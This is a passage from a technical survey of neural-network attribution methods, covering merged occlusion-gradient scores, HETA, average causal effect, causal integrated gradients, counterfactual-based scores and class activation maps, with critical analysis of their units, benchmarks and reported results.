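The corrections in the previous section are meant to bring a gradient estimate closer to an exact effect. Other methods combine interventional and gradient information into a new score, usually for input features such as words or table columns. A merged score may no longer estimate the effect of any particular change, which makes it harder to check. Its usefulness depends on whether the parts have the same units, who sets their weights and whether one part determines most of the result.

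### Averaging occlusion and gradients

The simplest way to merge two scores is to average them. Badger (2022), in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, turns each row of a table into a string of characters and trains a small network to predict a value from it. Each character then gets two scores:

- Occlusion: replace the character with one that never occurs in the data, and record the absolute change in the output.
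- Gradient times input: multiply the absolute gradient by the input. Each character enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1, so this keeps only the gradient for the character that is actually there.

Badger divides each set of scores by its largest value and averages the two:

merged score = ½ × (occlusion ÷ largest occlusion + gradient score ÷ largest gradient score).

The score of a table column is the highest merged score among its characters.

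Badger merges the two signals because occlusion measures the effect of a finite change while the gradient predicts the effect of an infinitesimal one, and the two often disagree.

Components 1, 2 and 3 of the eight-component example can serve as three input features. Their exact effects replace the occlusion scores, and the sizes of their gradient estimates replace gradient times input.

| Feature | Occlusion | Gradient score | Occlusion, normalised | Gradient, normalised | Average |
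|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

Feature 3 ranks first, although it has the smallest occlusion effect. Averaging partly protects against missing a feature, since the top feature on either measure always scores at least 0.5. But the average doesn't describe the effect of either the finite change or the infinitesimal one.

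Dividing by the largest value puts both signals on a scale from 0 to 1, but it makes each feature's score depend on the others. If the researcher leaves out feature 3, the largest gradient score falls from 4 to 1.5. Feature 1 then gets an average of 0.75 and overtakes feature 2, which stays at 0.50, even though neither feature has changed. The normalisation also removes the overall size of the effects, so a row where occlusions barely change the prediction can get the same scores as a row where they change it a lot.

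The evidence for the average is limited. Badger trained networks on artificial tables with known formulas. When the output was ten times the value of one column, the characters that determined it had the highest score in most rows. Small and large changes should give similar answers for such a linear formula, so it's a poor test of whether merging helps. Each signal also gave consistent results on its own. Badger shows heat maps for two nonlinear formulas and for data on Titanic passengers, but doesn't compare the average with occlusion alone or with other attribution methods.

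Occluding every feature already measures the exact effect of each replacement. Merging in the gradient then saves no computation and can move the score away from the measured effect. Showing the two scores in separate columns would avoid this and still keep the gradient's information about small changes.

### HETA's three terms

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, merge three signals for language models that write one token at a time. The score of input token i for a chosen output token is

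score = Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ).

Mᵢ is a gate based on attention. For each attention head, HETA follows the attention weights along paths from token i to the position where the model predicts the output token. It multiplies the result by the size of the information that the head would pass on from token i. HETA then sums these products over all heads and layers and scales the sums so that the gates of all tokens add up to 1.

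Sᵢ measures curvature. HETA takes the Hessian of the output token's log-probability with respect to the token embeddings, multiplies it by random vectors of +1s and −1s using Hessian-vector products, and sums the absolute values of the entries for token i.

For the interventional part, Iᵢ, HETA masks token i, reruns the model and computes the KL divergence between the original and new next-token distributions.

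The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

The terms have different units. The KL divergence depends only on the model's outputs, but the curvature also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose an engineer doubles every embedding and adjusts the next layer to compensate. The model gives the same output for every prompt, but the curvature falls to a quarter. In this invented example with three tokens, that is enough to change the ranking:

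| Token | Gate | Curvature | KL divergence | Score | Score after doubling the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.075 | 0.056 |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.105 |
| C | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.131 |

Token B ranks first before the change and token C afterwards. Equal values of β and γ therefore don't give curvature and masking equal influence. Zhang and Wang's curvature correction avoids this problem by multiplying the curvature by the squared change in activation, which gives a result in units of the output score.

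The example also shows that the gate can outweigh the measured effect of masking. Masking token A changes the output far more than masking either of the others, but A gets the lowest score both times because its gate is 0.05. A token with a gate of zero gets a score of zero, however much masking it changes the output. Yet the gate is computed largely from attention weights, which Pramanik and colleagues themselves argue are not reliable evidence of causal influence.

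Neither the curvature term nor the KL divergence has a sign. Suppose the model assigns two words a probability of 0.5 each. If masking one token lowers the first word's probability to 0.2 and masking another raises it to 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.22 in both cases. HETA's score therefore doesn't distinguish the token that supported the first word from the one that suppressed it.

The curvature term in the main text also leaves out interactions between tokens, because its formula uses only random vectors confined to token i and keeps only the part of the result at token i. Pramanik and colleagues say that the term captures these interactions, and their appendix defines it with all of the Hessian's entries in token i's rows. If each of the eight components were a token with a one-number embedding, the main-text formula would give 6 to components 2 and 3 and 0 to all the others, including the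 pair 7 and 8. Component 1 would get 0 because it is linear, so only masking could detect it.

### HETA's ablations and benchmarks

Pramanik and colleagues tested several reduced versions of HETA on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Soft-NC and Soft-NS measure how perturbing the input according to the attribution scores shifts the output distribution. DSA measures how well the scores match labelled evidence. Higher values are better for all three metrics.

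| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| KL only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Curvature and KL, no gate | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Curvature and KL, equal gates | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

In these results, no single term accounts for all of the method's performance. Another test moved internal values from a context with the relevant evidence into one without it, and checked whether a token from the evidence had one of the five highest scores. The full method succeeded in 86% of cases. Removing curvature made the smallest difference, lowering the success rate to 77%, compared with 73% without KL divergence and 70% without the gate. The best existing method, ReAGent, reached 68%.

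They also varied the weights while keeping their sum at 1. They measured alignment with an F1 score, which combines the share of top-scoring tokens that are labelled as evidence with the share of labelled tokens that are among the top-scoring ones.

| β (curvature) | γ (KL) | Alignment (F1) | Rank correlation after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
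| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The last column compares token rankings for active and passive versions of a sentence. Equal weights did best on both measures, but they may not be best for a model with differently scaled embeddings. The theoretical appendix describes using cross-validation to choose the weights that best predict how masking changes the output, but the experiments set both weights to 0.5 except when varying them.

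Some ablation results don't match the descriptions of the versions tested. Pramanik and colleagues describe "KL only" as having neither curvature nor gate, while setting β to 0 in the weight test should keep the gate. Yet the two have identical results on all three measures they share. The same is true of "curvature only" and β = 1. The single-term versions may therefore have kept the gate, in which case Pramanik and colleagues never tested plain masking, the most obvious baseline.

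The difference between the last two versions in the ablation table is also puzzling. Equal gates multiply every token's score by the same number, so they cannot change how the tokens rank. But the rank correlation after rephrasing was 0.68 without a gate and 0.61 with equal gates. Noise from the random vectors might explain some of this difference.

HETA's lead over existing methods also depends heavily on the test. On a dataset of long-range word relationships, its Soft-NC with GPT-J was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the best competitor. On a standard deletion test with the same data and model, it scored 0.60 and the best competitor, GiLOT, scored 0.59. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.04, so this 0.01 difference hardly separates the two methods. HETA may also have an advantage in tests that perturb tokens, because its KL term already measures the effect of masking them.

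In a more direct test, Pramanik and colleagues patched the internal contributions of individual tokens and measured the drop in the correct answer's log-probability. In GPT-J, the rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.78 for HETA, 0.53 for HETA without its gate and 0.41 for gradients. A baseline that ranked tokens only by interventions reached 0.62. Ranking tokens by the same effects used in the test would give a correlation of 1, so this baseline must have used a different intervention. This is evidence that HETA's scores are related to causal effects, but it doesn't show that HETA is better than measuring those effects directly.

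### An alignment score above 1

Pramanik and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 examples to test whether attribution methods find the relevant evidence. Each example joins a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. In one example, a story about a woman returning to her village after a storm is followed by a statement that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves. The question is where photosynthesis takes place, so a good explanation of the model's answer should focus on the science passage.

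DSA, short for Dependent Sentence Attribution, is meant to measure this. According to the appendix, the researcher scales the scores so that they add up to 1 over both passages, then computes

DSA = total score of the labelled evidence − total score of the story passage.

The stated formula gives values from −1 to 1, reaching 1 when all of the score is on the evidence. It cannot have produced the values reported for HETA, which are 4.80 with GPT-J and 5.10 with Llama-3.1-70B, or those for four other methods, which range from 2.10 to 3.60 with GPT-J.

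Pramanik and colleagues state in both the main text and the appendix that the scores add up to 1, and they don't describe any later rescaling. If the values were percentages, 4.80 would mean that HETA put only 4.8 percentage points more of its score on the evidence than on the story. That would be a weak result, and they don't describe the numbers as percentages. It would be worth checking how their released code calculates DSA before using the metric.

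The ablation results also cast doubt on the DSA figures. After scaling, a sum of curvature and KL scores is a weighted average of the two sets of scores, so on each example its DSA must lie between the values for curvature alone and KL alone. The reported averages are 2.97 for curvature, 2.74 for KL and only 1.68 for their ungated sum. This could happen if the weighting varied unfavourably between examples, or if the curvature-only and KL-only versions kept the gate. But the full method, with a gate, has a DSA of 4.70, far above all three. Until someone explains the calculation, the DSA figures aren't good evidence for HETA, even as a ranking of methods.

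Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, produced the labels used in the results table, although its caption says that higher values mean better agreement with "human-annotated tokens". The dataset keeps only the tokens that both models marked. Two human experts checked a sample of 200 examples. The labels seem reasonably accurate, since about 93% of the labeled tokens were correct and the labels included about 88% of the tokens that the experts marked.

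Even perfect labels would only identify the words that support the answer. GPT-J might have learned during training that photosynthesis takes place in leaves, so it could answer without using the science passage. A correct explanation would then put most of its score on the question and get a poor DSA.

### HETA's runtime

Pramanik and colleagues used a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. For 1,000 examples of 512 tokens with GPT-J, they report:

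| Version | Seconds | Deletion test (AOPC) | Alignment (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 455 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Simplified Hessian (rank 64) | 330 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Curvature from six layers | 305 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Squared gradients instead of curvature | 240 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

At 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds, while a version with the simplified Hessian and overlapping windows of 512 tokens took 580. The windows can miss relationships between distant parts of a long text.

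These times are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Masking each of 512 tokens separately takes 512 model runs per example, and the full method also needs Hessian-vector products. The reported 0.455 seconds per example leaves less than a millisecond for each masked run. One run of a 6-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes about 6 trillion operations. The A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion per second in the usual 16-bit precision, so 512 runs would take at least 10 seconds. Reusing the results for tokens before the masked one would save only about half of that time.

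The timed version may have masked far fewer tokens or used some other shortcut. Another table lists the same 455 seconds for sequences of 1,024 tokens, which suggests an error in at least one of the two tables. For Llama-3.1-70B, the reported peak memory is 74.5 GB, although the model's weights alone take about 140 GB in 16-bit precision. Anyone planning a larger analysis with HETA should first measure its time and memory use on a few examples.

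### Average causal effect

Curvature can also replace interventions that would be too expensive to run. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, want to know a network's average output when someone sets input i to a value α and the other inputs vary as usual. They write this average as E[y | do(xᵢ = α)]. Measuring it directly takes one run for every training example and every value of α. They approximate it as follows:

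1. Compute the mean of each input over the training data, and replace the mean of input i with α. Call the resulting list μ.
2. Approximate the network f around μ with a second-order Taylor expansion. This has a constant term f(μ), a term for the slopes and a term for the curvature.
3. Average the expansion over the training data. The slope term disappears because the average of xⱼ − μⱼ is zero for every other input, and input i doesn't vary at all.
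4. Replace the products (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ) in the curvature term with their averages, which are the covariances of the inputs.

The result is

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ),

where H is the Hessian at μ and every covariance that involves input i is zero. The average causal effect of xᵢ = α is this value minus its own average over the range of possible values of α.

For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², where x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. When x₁ = 1, the first term is f(1, 1) = 1. The second derivative with respect to x₂ is 2, so the second-order term adds ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. The total of 1.25 is exact, since the average of x₂² is 1² + 0.25. The average over the range of x₁ is 0.625, so the average causal effect of x₁ = 1 is 1.25 − 0.625 = 0.625.

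Both terms have the units of the output, and Taylor's theorem sets their weights, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. The covariances serve the same purpose as the size of the change in Zhang and Wang's correction. If the researcher rescales an input, the changes in its covariance and curvature cancel out in their product.

The derivation assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. They may still be correlated through a common cause, as neighbouring pixels are, since painting over one pixel doesn't change the next. But if one input causes another, as income may affect savings, the training means no longer describe an applicant whose income changes. The assumption also fails for recurrent networks that feed their outputs back in as inputs. For these networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues run the network on the training sequences with the changed value and compute new means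 and covariances.

The network should also be smooth. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so the curvature term misses the points where the slope changes suddenly.

A full Hessian would be too large for images, but the formula only needs the curvature along the main directions in which the inputs vary together. With this shortcut, one calculation for a network that reads handwritten digits took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 for the exact version. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid repeating the calculation for every value of α by computing it for several values and fitting a polynomial.

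The method was compared with integrated gradients on a small recurrent network that classified sequences of numbers. Only the first three numbers in each sequence were supposed to matter.

| Position | Average causal effect | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed by noise, out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Replacing the third number with noise changed no predictions, so the network had learned not to use it. The average causal effect correctly gave it a score of zero, while integrated gradients didn't. The evidence is mixed on whether the average causal effect was also right to rank the second number above the first. Replacing the second number with noise changed only nine predictions, but it raised the average test error slightly more than replacing the first did.

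Averaging over the other inputs also changes what the score measures. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider the function *ab* with a reference value of 2 for both inputs. With *a* = 3, integrated gradients attribute 3.5 to *a* when *b* = 5 and 51 when *b* = 100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because *a* has the same value both times. However, changing *a* has a much larger effect when *b* is 100, so the larger attribution makes sense as an explanation of that prediction.

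The average causal effect would be the same for both inputs, so it is better suited to describing the model's overall behaviour. It can also miss a feature's influence completely. If b takes positive and negative values that average to zero, the average causal effect of a is zero for every value of a, even though a affects nearly every prediction.

### Integrated gradients with a causal graph

When some inputs cause others, a researcher may want to give the causes credit for their indirect effects. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a known causal graph to integrated gradients. Its main application is gene activity, where some genes produce proteins that regulate other genes. Integrated gradients tends to give most of the credit to the regulated genes, but a biologist may be looking for the regulators.

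For each feature j with causes in the graph, the method trains a surrogate model sⱼ to predict the feature from those causes. The part that the surrogate cannot predict is the residual hⱼ. The path is the same straight line as in ordinary integrated gradients, and α is again the fraction covered. The attribution of feature i is

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(dhᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα,

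where the sum covers the features that i causes directly. The first integral is the direct effect, and the second is the indirect effect through other features.

Suppose a model outputs x₂, x₁ causes x₂, and the surrogate for x₂ is s₂ = 2x₁. The reference is 0 for both features, and the input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The surrogate predicts 2 of the 3 units of x₂, leaving a residual of 1.

| Feature | Integrated gradients | Causal integrated gradients |
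|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 |

Both columns add up to the output of 3, because the causal graph only changes how the total is divided among the features. In practice, the residual's slope comes from small differences between path points, which adds some numerical error. On artificial data with 100 path points, the sum of the scores differed from the total by 0.14% to 0.20% on average.

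The formula follows only one causal link. If x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₃ and the model uses only x₃, then x₁ gets no credit. Michiels and colleagues also have a version that follows two links, which would give x₁ credit. A cause three links away would still get none unless it had a shorter causal path to a feature the model uses.

Experiments on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features compared causal integrated gradients with ordinary integrated gradients and with causal Shapley values, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). A feature's true effect was the change in the model's expected output when an intervention moved that feature from its reference value to its actual value. Accuracy was measured by the rank correlation between these effects and each method's scores. For features with no causes of their own, causal integrated gradients reached a nearly perfect correlation, with causal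 Shapley values close behind and ordinary integrated gradients much less accurate. Causal integrated gradients was also the most accurate method over all features.

Explaining 100 samples took minutes with this method and hours with causal Shapley values. When the graph is sparse, the method's time per sample grows in proportion to the number of features. The time for sampled causal Shapley values grows with the square of the number of features, and the number of steps in an exact calculation doubles with each added feature.

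The comparison favoured the new method in some respects. The model was linear, and both methods used the true formulas linking the features, so there was no error from a learned surrogate. Michiels and colleagues also used fewer samples for the Shapley methods as the number of features grew, which saved time but may have reduced those methods' accuracy.

The tests on gene data used learned surrogates and covered thousands of genes, too many to compute causal Shapley values. On simulated cells with a known regulatory network, the new method identified the main regulators better than every other attribution method tested. On real immune cells treated with interferon-β, a protein that activates antiviral defences, it ranked the responsive regulators higher than integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did, but those two methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. The better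 choice depends on whether a biologist wants to find the causes of the response or its largest effects.

The method has no weights to set, but its scores depend on the causal graph in a similar way. Removing or reversing links in the graph made the scores worse, while adding false links had little effect. An unknown common cause can also distort the scores. Because the method gives credit to features that the model never uses, Michiels and colleagues don't recommend it for debugging a model.

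### Attribution from a counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change to get a different prediction, for example what would turn a rejected loan application into an approved one. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, search for several such changed inputs and use the gradients from the search to score the features. The search starts from random values and changes them by gradient descent to reduce

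loss = validity + λ₁ proximity + λ₂ sparsity + λ₃ plausibility + λ₄ (1 − diversity) + a penalty for invalid categories.

Validity is low when the model makes the desired prediction. Proximity measures the distance from the original input, and sparsity counts the changed features. Plausibility is low when the new input resembles real data, and diversity is high when the suggestions differ from one another. The user sets the weights λ₁ to λ₄ and can fix some features or limit the direction in which they change, so that the search doesn't suggest lowering a person's age, for example. If the final loss is too high, the algorithm adds random noise to the changed features and tries again.

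Feature i then gets the score

| (1/T) Σₜ ∂f(xₜ)/∂xᵢ |,

where f is the model's output, xₜ is the changed input at step t and T is the number of steps.

The proximity term divides each change by the feature's typical spread, which makes changes in income and age comparable. The attribution has no such adjustment. It also leaves out how far each feature moved, unlike integrated gradients. Suppose the search raises an applicant's income by 20 thousand and the user has fixed the applicant's age:

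| Feature | Average gradient | Change | GradCFA score | Gradient times change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.01 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Age (years) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Age gets the higher score, although only income changed the prediction. If the table listed income in single units of currency instead of thousands, its score would be a thousand times smaller. Putting all features on a common scale first would fix the units problem, but age would still get credit for a change it didn't cause. Positive and negative gradients can also cancel during the search, so a feature whose effect reverses may get a score near zero.

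The user's weights affect the attribution indirectly, by changing which inputs the search visits. The sparsity term, weighted by λ₂, counts a feature as changed once it has moved by more than a fixed amount, so the term's gradient is zero except at that threshold, where it is undefined. Increasing λ₂ therefore doesn't push gradient descent toward changing fewer features. It can only affect whether the final loss is low enough to stop.

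The counterfactual is easier to verify than the feature scores because running the model on the changed input shows whether the prediction changes. The researcher can then restore the original features one at a time, and in pairs when features may substitute for each other, to find out which changes were necessary.

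## Intervening on hidden units and tracing their effect to the input

The methods in the previous section score input features directly. In a two-stage explanation, the researcher first intervenes on hidden units to find those that matter for the prediction, then shows which parts of the input drive them. For example, the first stage might show that an image classifier relied on a unit that detects wheels, and the second might show which part of the picture activated that unit. Either stage can be wrong while the other is right, and researchers have tested the first much more often than the second.

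### Class activation maps

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a coarse grid of activations showing where the filter responded. A class activation map combines the channels of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer, into a heat map:

map = ReLU(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …).

Here Aₖ is the grid of channel k and wₖ is its weight for the class being explained. The researcher enlarges the result to the size of the image and overlays it.

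Grad-CAM, a widely used version, sets each weight to the average gradient of the class score over the channel's cells. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, get the weights from interventions instead. They set channel k to zero, run the later layers again and compute

wₖ = (y − yₖ)/y,

where y is the original class score and yₖ is the score without channel k.

Suppose a layer has three channels on a 2×2 grid, and the later layers compute y = min(2s₁, 6) + 2s₂ − s₃, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the sums of each channel's activations.

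| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Ablation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The sums are 4, 3 and 2, so the score is 6 + 6 − 2 = 10. Removing channel 1 or channel 2 lowers the score to 4, and removing channel 3 raises it to 12. The ablation weights are therefore 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. The gradients are 0, 2 and −1. The first is 0 because channel 1 is above its limit, so a small change in it has no effect. The gradient map misses the top left corner, although the channel active there contributes 6 points.

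With ablation weights, the map includes the size of each activation twice, because an ablation effect already reflects that size and the map then multiplies by the activation. Gradient weights avoid this because a gradient gives the effect per unit of activation. As with HETA's curvature term, the result depends on an arbitrary scale. If an engineer makes channel 2's activations ten times larger and divides the next layer's weights by ten, the ablation weights stay the same, but the top right cell rises from 1.2 to 12. Dividing each channel's effect by the sum of its activations would avoid this.

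Desai and Ramaswamy compared the two kinds of map on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each image and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell.

| Network | Pixels kept | Average drop, Ablation-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01% | 31.70% |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% |
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.38% | 80.65% |

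We would expect the near tie on ResNet-50 because that network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer and passes the averages through one linear layer, so gradients predict the effects of ablation on the class score exactly. VGG-16 and AlexNet have several nonlinear layers after their last convolutional layer, so gradients can mispredict these effects.

Desai and Ramaswamy also altered a photograph of a boxer dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%. The ablation map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but the map does little to explain why the confidence fell.

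### Masking the image with a channel

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also avoids gradients, but it intervenes on the image rather than the channels. It enlarges each channel's grid to the size of the image, rescales the grid's values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by them. The increase in the class score from a baseline image to this masked image determines the channel's weight.

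The published algorithm passes these score changes through a softmax so that the weights add up to 1. If the three masked images changed the score by 2, 1 and −1, the weights would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Even the channel whose region lowers the score gets a positive weight, so the map cannot show evidence against the class.

In one example from the Score-CAM paper, the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score less than two channels with lower weights did. On 2,000 ImageNet images with half the pixels removed, VGG-16's confidence fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test probably favours Score-CAM, which also masks the image and records the class score. *FD-CAM* (2022) later combined score-based weights with gradient-based ones.

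### Responsibility, necessity and sufficiency

Removing one channel at a time misses channels that can replace each other. CexCNN, which Hichem Debbi published in 2021, instead weights each filter by its responsibility, a measure from the theory of actual causation. If k other filters must be removed before removing this one changes the prediction, its responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

For the prediction "the score is at least 10" in the eight-component example, component 7 is a cause by itself, so its responsibility is 1. Components 4 and 5 are a cause only as a pair, so each has a responsibility of ½. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) object in *SUNY* that responsibility depends on the number of removals and not on how far the output moves, so a filter that barely tips the prediction can get the same responsibility as one that reverses it completely.

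Their own method measures the size of the effect in two ways. Let p be the original probability of the class:

- Necessity effect of a set of filters: (p − probability without the set)/p.
- Sufficiency effect of the set: (probability with only the set)/p.

Necessity corresponds to removing components from the full state, and sufficiency to adding them to an empty one. To score a filter, Xuan and colleagues combine it with various groups of other filters, divide each group's effect equally among its members and add up the filter's shares. They then use the necessity and sufficiency scores as weights for two separate maps.

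In a photograph of a dog sled, the sled was necessary for the prediction and the dog was sufficient. In tests on birds, the sufficiency maps highlighted the head and neck that several kingfisher species share, while the necessity maps highlighted the belly, which distinguishes them. A single map would merge these two kinds of evidence.

However, the method first measures each filter alone and forms groups only from filters with relatively large effects. Suppose p is 0.8, removing either of two filters changes nothing, and removing both lowers p to 0.2. Their joint necessity effect is 0.75, or 0.375 per filter. But their individual effects are 0, so the first step may discard both before the method tests them together.

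Xuan and colleagues offer two versions. SUNY-filter sets filters to zero, and SUNY-feature masks the image with the channels, as Score-CAM does. They compared both with other methods by deleting pixels in order of importance and then by restoring them. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the average class probabilities along the way were:

| Method | Source of the weights | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
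|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 0.110 | 0.611 |
| CexCNN | removing filters | 0.116 | 0.603 |
| Score-CAM | masking the image | 0.107 | 0.638 |
| SUNY-filter | removing filters | 0.102 | 0.639 |
| SUNY-feature | masking the image | 0.101 | 0.647 |

CexCNN did worse overall than Grad-CAM in all four combinations of network and dataset, so weights from interventions don't guarantee a better map. SUNY-feature did slightly better than SUNY-filter in all four, but the order reversed when Xuan and colleagues measured how much of the map fell inside a box drawn around the object. That test depends on where the object is, but the network may also use the background.

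### Cutting connections

The 2024 method of Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervenes on the connections between units. It works backwards from the predicted class:

1. For each unit in the last hidden layer, set the weight of its connection to the class output to zero and record the change in the output on many images of that class.
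2. Use a t-test at the 5% level to decide whether the average change differs from zero.
3. Call the unit critical if cutting the connection significantly lowers the output, and harmful if it significantly raises it.
4. Move back one layer, cut each unit's connections to the critical units found so far, and repeat the test.

Cutting only the connections to critical units saves work in large networks. The map then shows how strongly the filters between these units respond at each position in the image. This step involves no intervention on the image.

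A t-test measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large it is. Suppose cutting a unit's connections lowers the output by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between images. With 50 images, t is −1.4 and the researcher drops the unit, but with 100 images, t is −2.0 and the researcher classes it as critical. If a layer had 512 units with no average effect, about 26 would still pass the test by chance.

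Ahmad and colleagues report that the selection is very stable. They repeated it 1,000 times, weakening the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, and 98% to 100% of the units appeared every time. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because halving every effect also halves the standard deviation and leaves t unchanged. Selecting the units from different images would be a harder test.

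They tested the maps' stability by adding noise to the images and recording the largest resulting change in the map. On all the networks they tried, their maps changed less than those of every other method. Part of this advantage comes from the method's design, since they select the units once for each class and use the same units for the clean and noisy images.

The method had no such lead in faithfulness, measured by replacing the highest-scoring image regions with their average colour. It matched the best existing method on two small datasets, and all the methods were similar on ImageNet. A map can be stable without being faithful. For example, a map that highlighted the centre of every picture would never change, whichever regions the network relied on.

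The evidence for the first stage is better. In four ImageNet networks, masking fewer than 20% of a class's critical units sharply reduced accuracy on that class. Half of a class's critical units made up at most 3.8% of a network's units, so the method had found a small group of units that the class depended on.

### Grouping contributions in CODEC

Most of the methods above date from 2019 to 2024 and produce one or two heat maps to explain a convolutional network's prediction. Methods from 2026 search for groups of hidden units that act together, and they extend to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

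Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call their method CODEC. It begins with integrated gradients for hidden units. Along the usual straight path from a baseline image to the actual one, hidden unit j receives

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα,

where hⱼ is the unit's activation and y is the output score. The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the unit, and the second is how fast the unit changes along the path. A unit that is very active but has no influence on the output gets zero.

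For ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues used the highest class score as y and took ten steps along the path. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions for each of 50,000 ImageNet images. The calculation took 4.1 hours for 16 layers, or 1.3 hours with a method that uses a single gradient. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each image's positive contributions from a small number of modes, which are weighted groups of channels. The modes explained 85% of the variation on average.

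This analysis relies on integrated gradients, which can differ from exact effects, so calling a contribution a causal effect overstates the result. After computing the contributions, Melander and colleagues intervened on the modes that correlated best with a class, either removing their main channels or keeping only those channels. Removing 2% of the channels for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else.

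This check matters because units can carry information about a class without supporting its prediction. For a vision transformer, Melander and colleagues also built modes from plain activations, and these correlated better with the image classes than the contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the activation modes for a class hurt predictions for other classes more than for that class.

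To trace a mode back to the image, Melander and colleagues follow only the gradients that pass through its channels. Pixel i gets

xᵢ × Σⱼ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ),

summed over the units in the mode. For two modes related to violins, the maps highlighted shiny wood and hands. The pixel scores add up to the mode's contribution if the researcher computes that from the same gradients. This shows that the division is complete, but a complete division can still give the credit to the wrong pixels.

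### Describing groups of neurons in ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, apply a similar idea to language models and add written descriptions. Their system first keeps the neurons whose activation times gradient exceeds 0.5% of the output score, using the modified gradients of relevance patching. Each neuron then gets two profiles:

- Input attribution: for each earlier token, the token's embedding times the gradient of the neuron's activation.
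- Output contribution: for each likely next token, the neuron's activation times the gradient of that token's logit.

Researchers usually describe a neuron by looking at the words on which it is most active, but attention can bring in information from much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's input attribution only in the first three layers.

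The system groups neurons if both their profiles are similar. To score a pair, it sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two values. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions score 0, which usually keeps them in separate groups.

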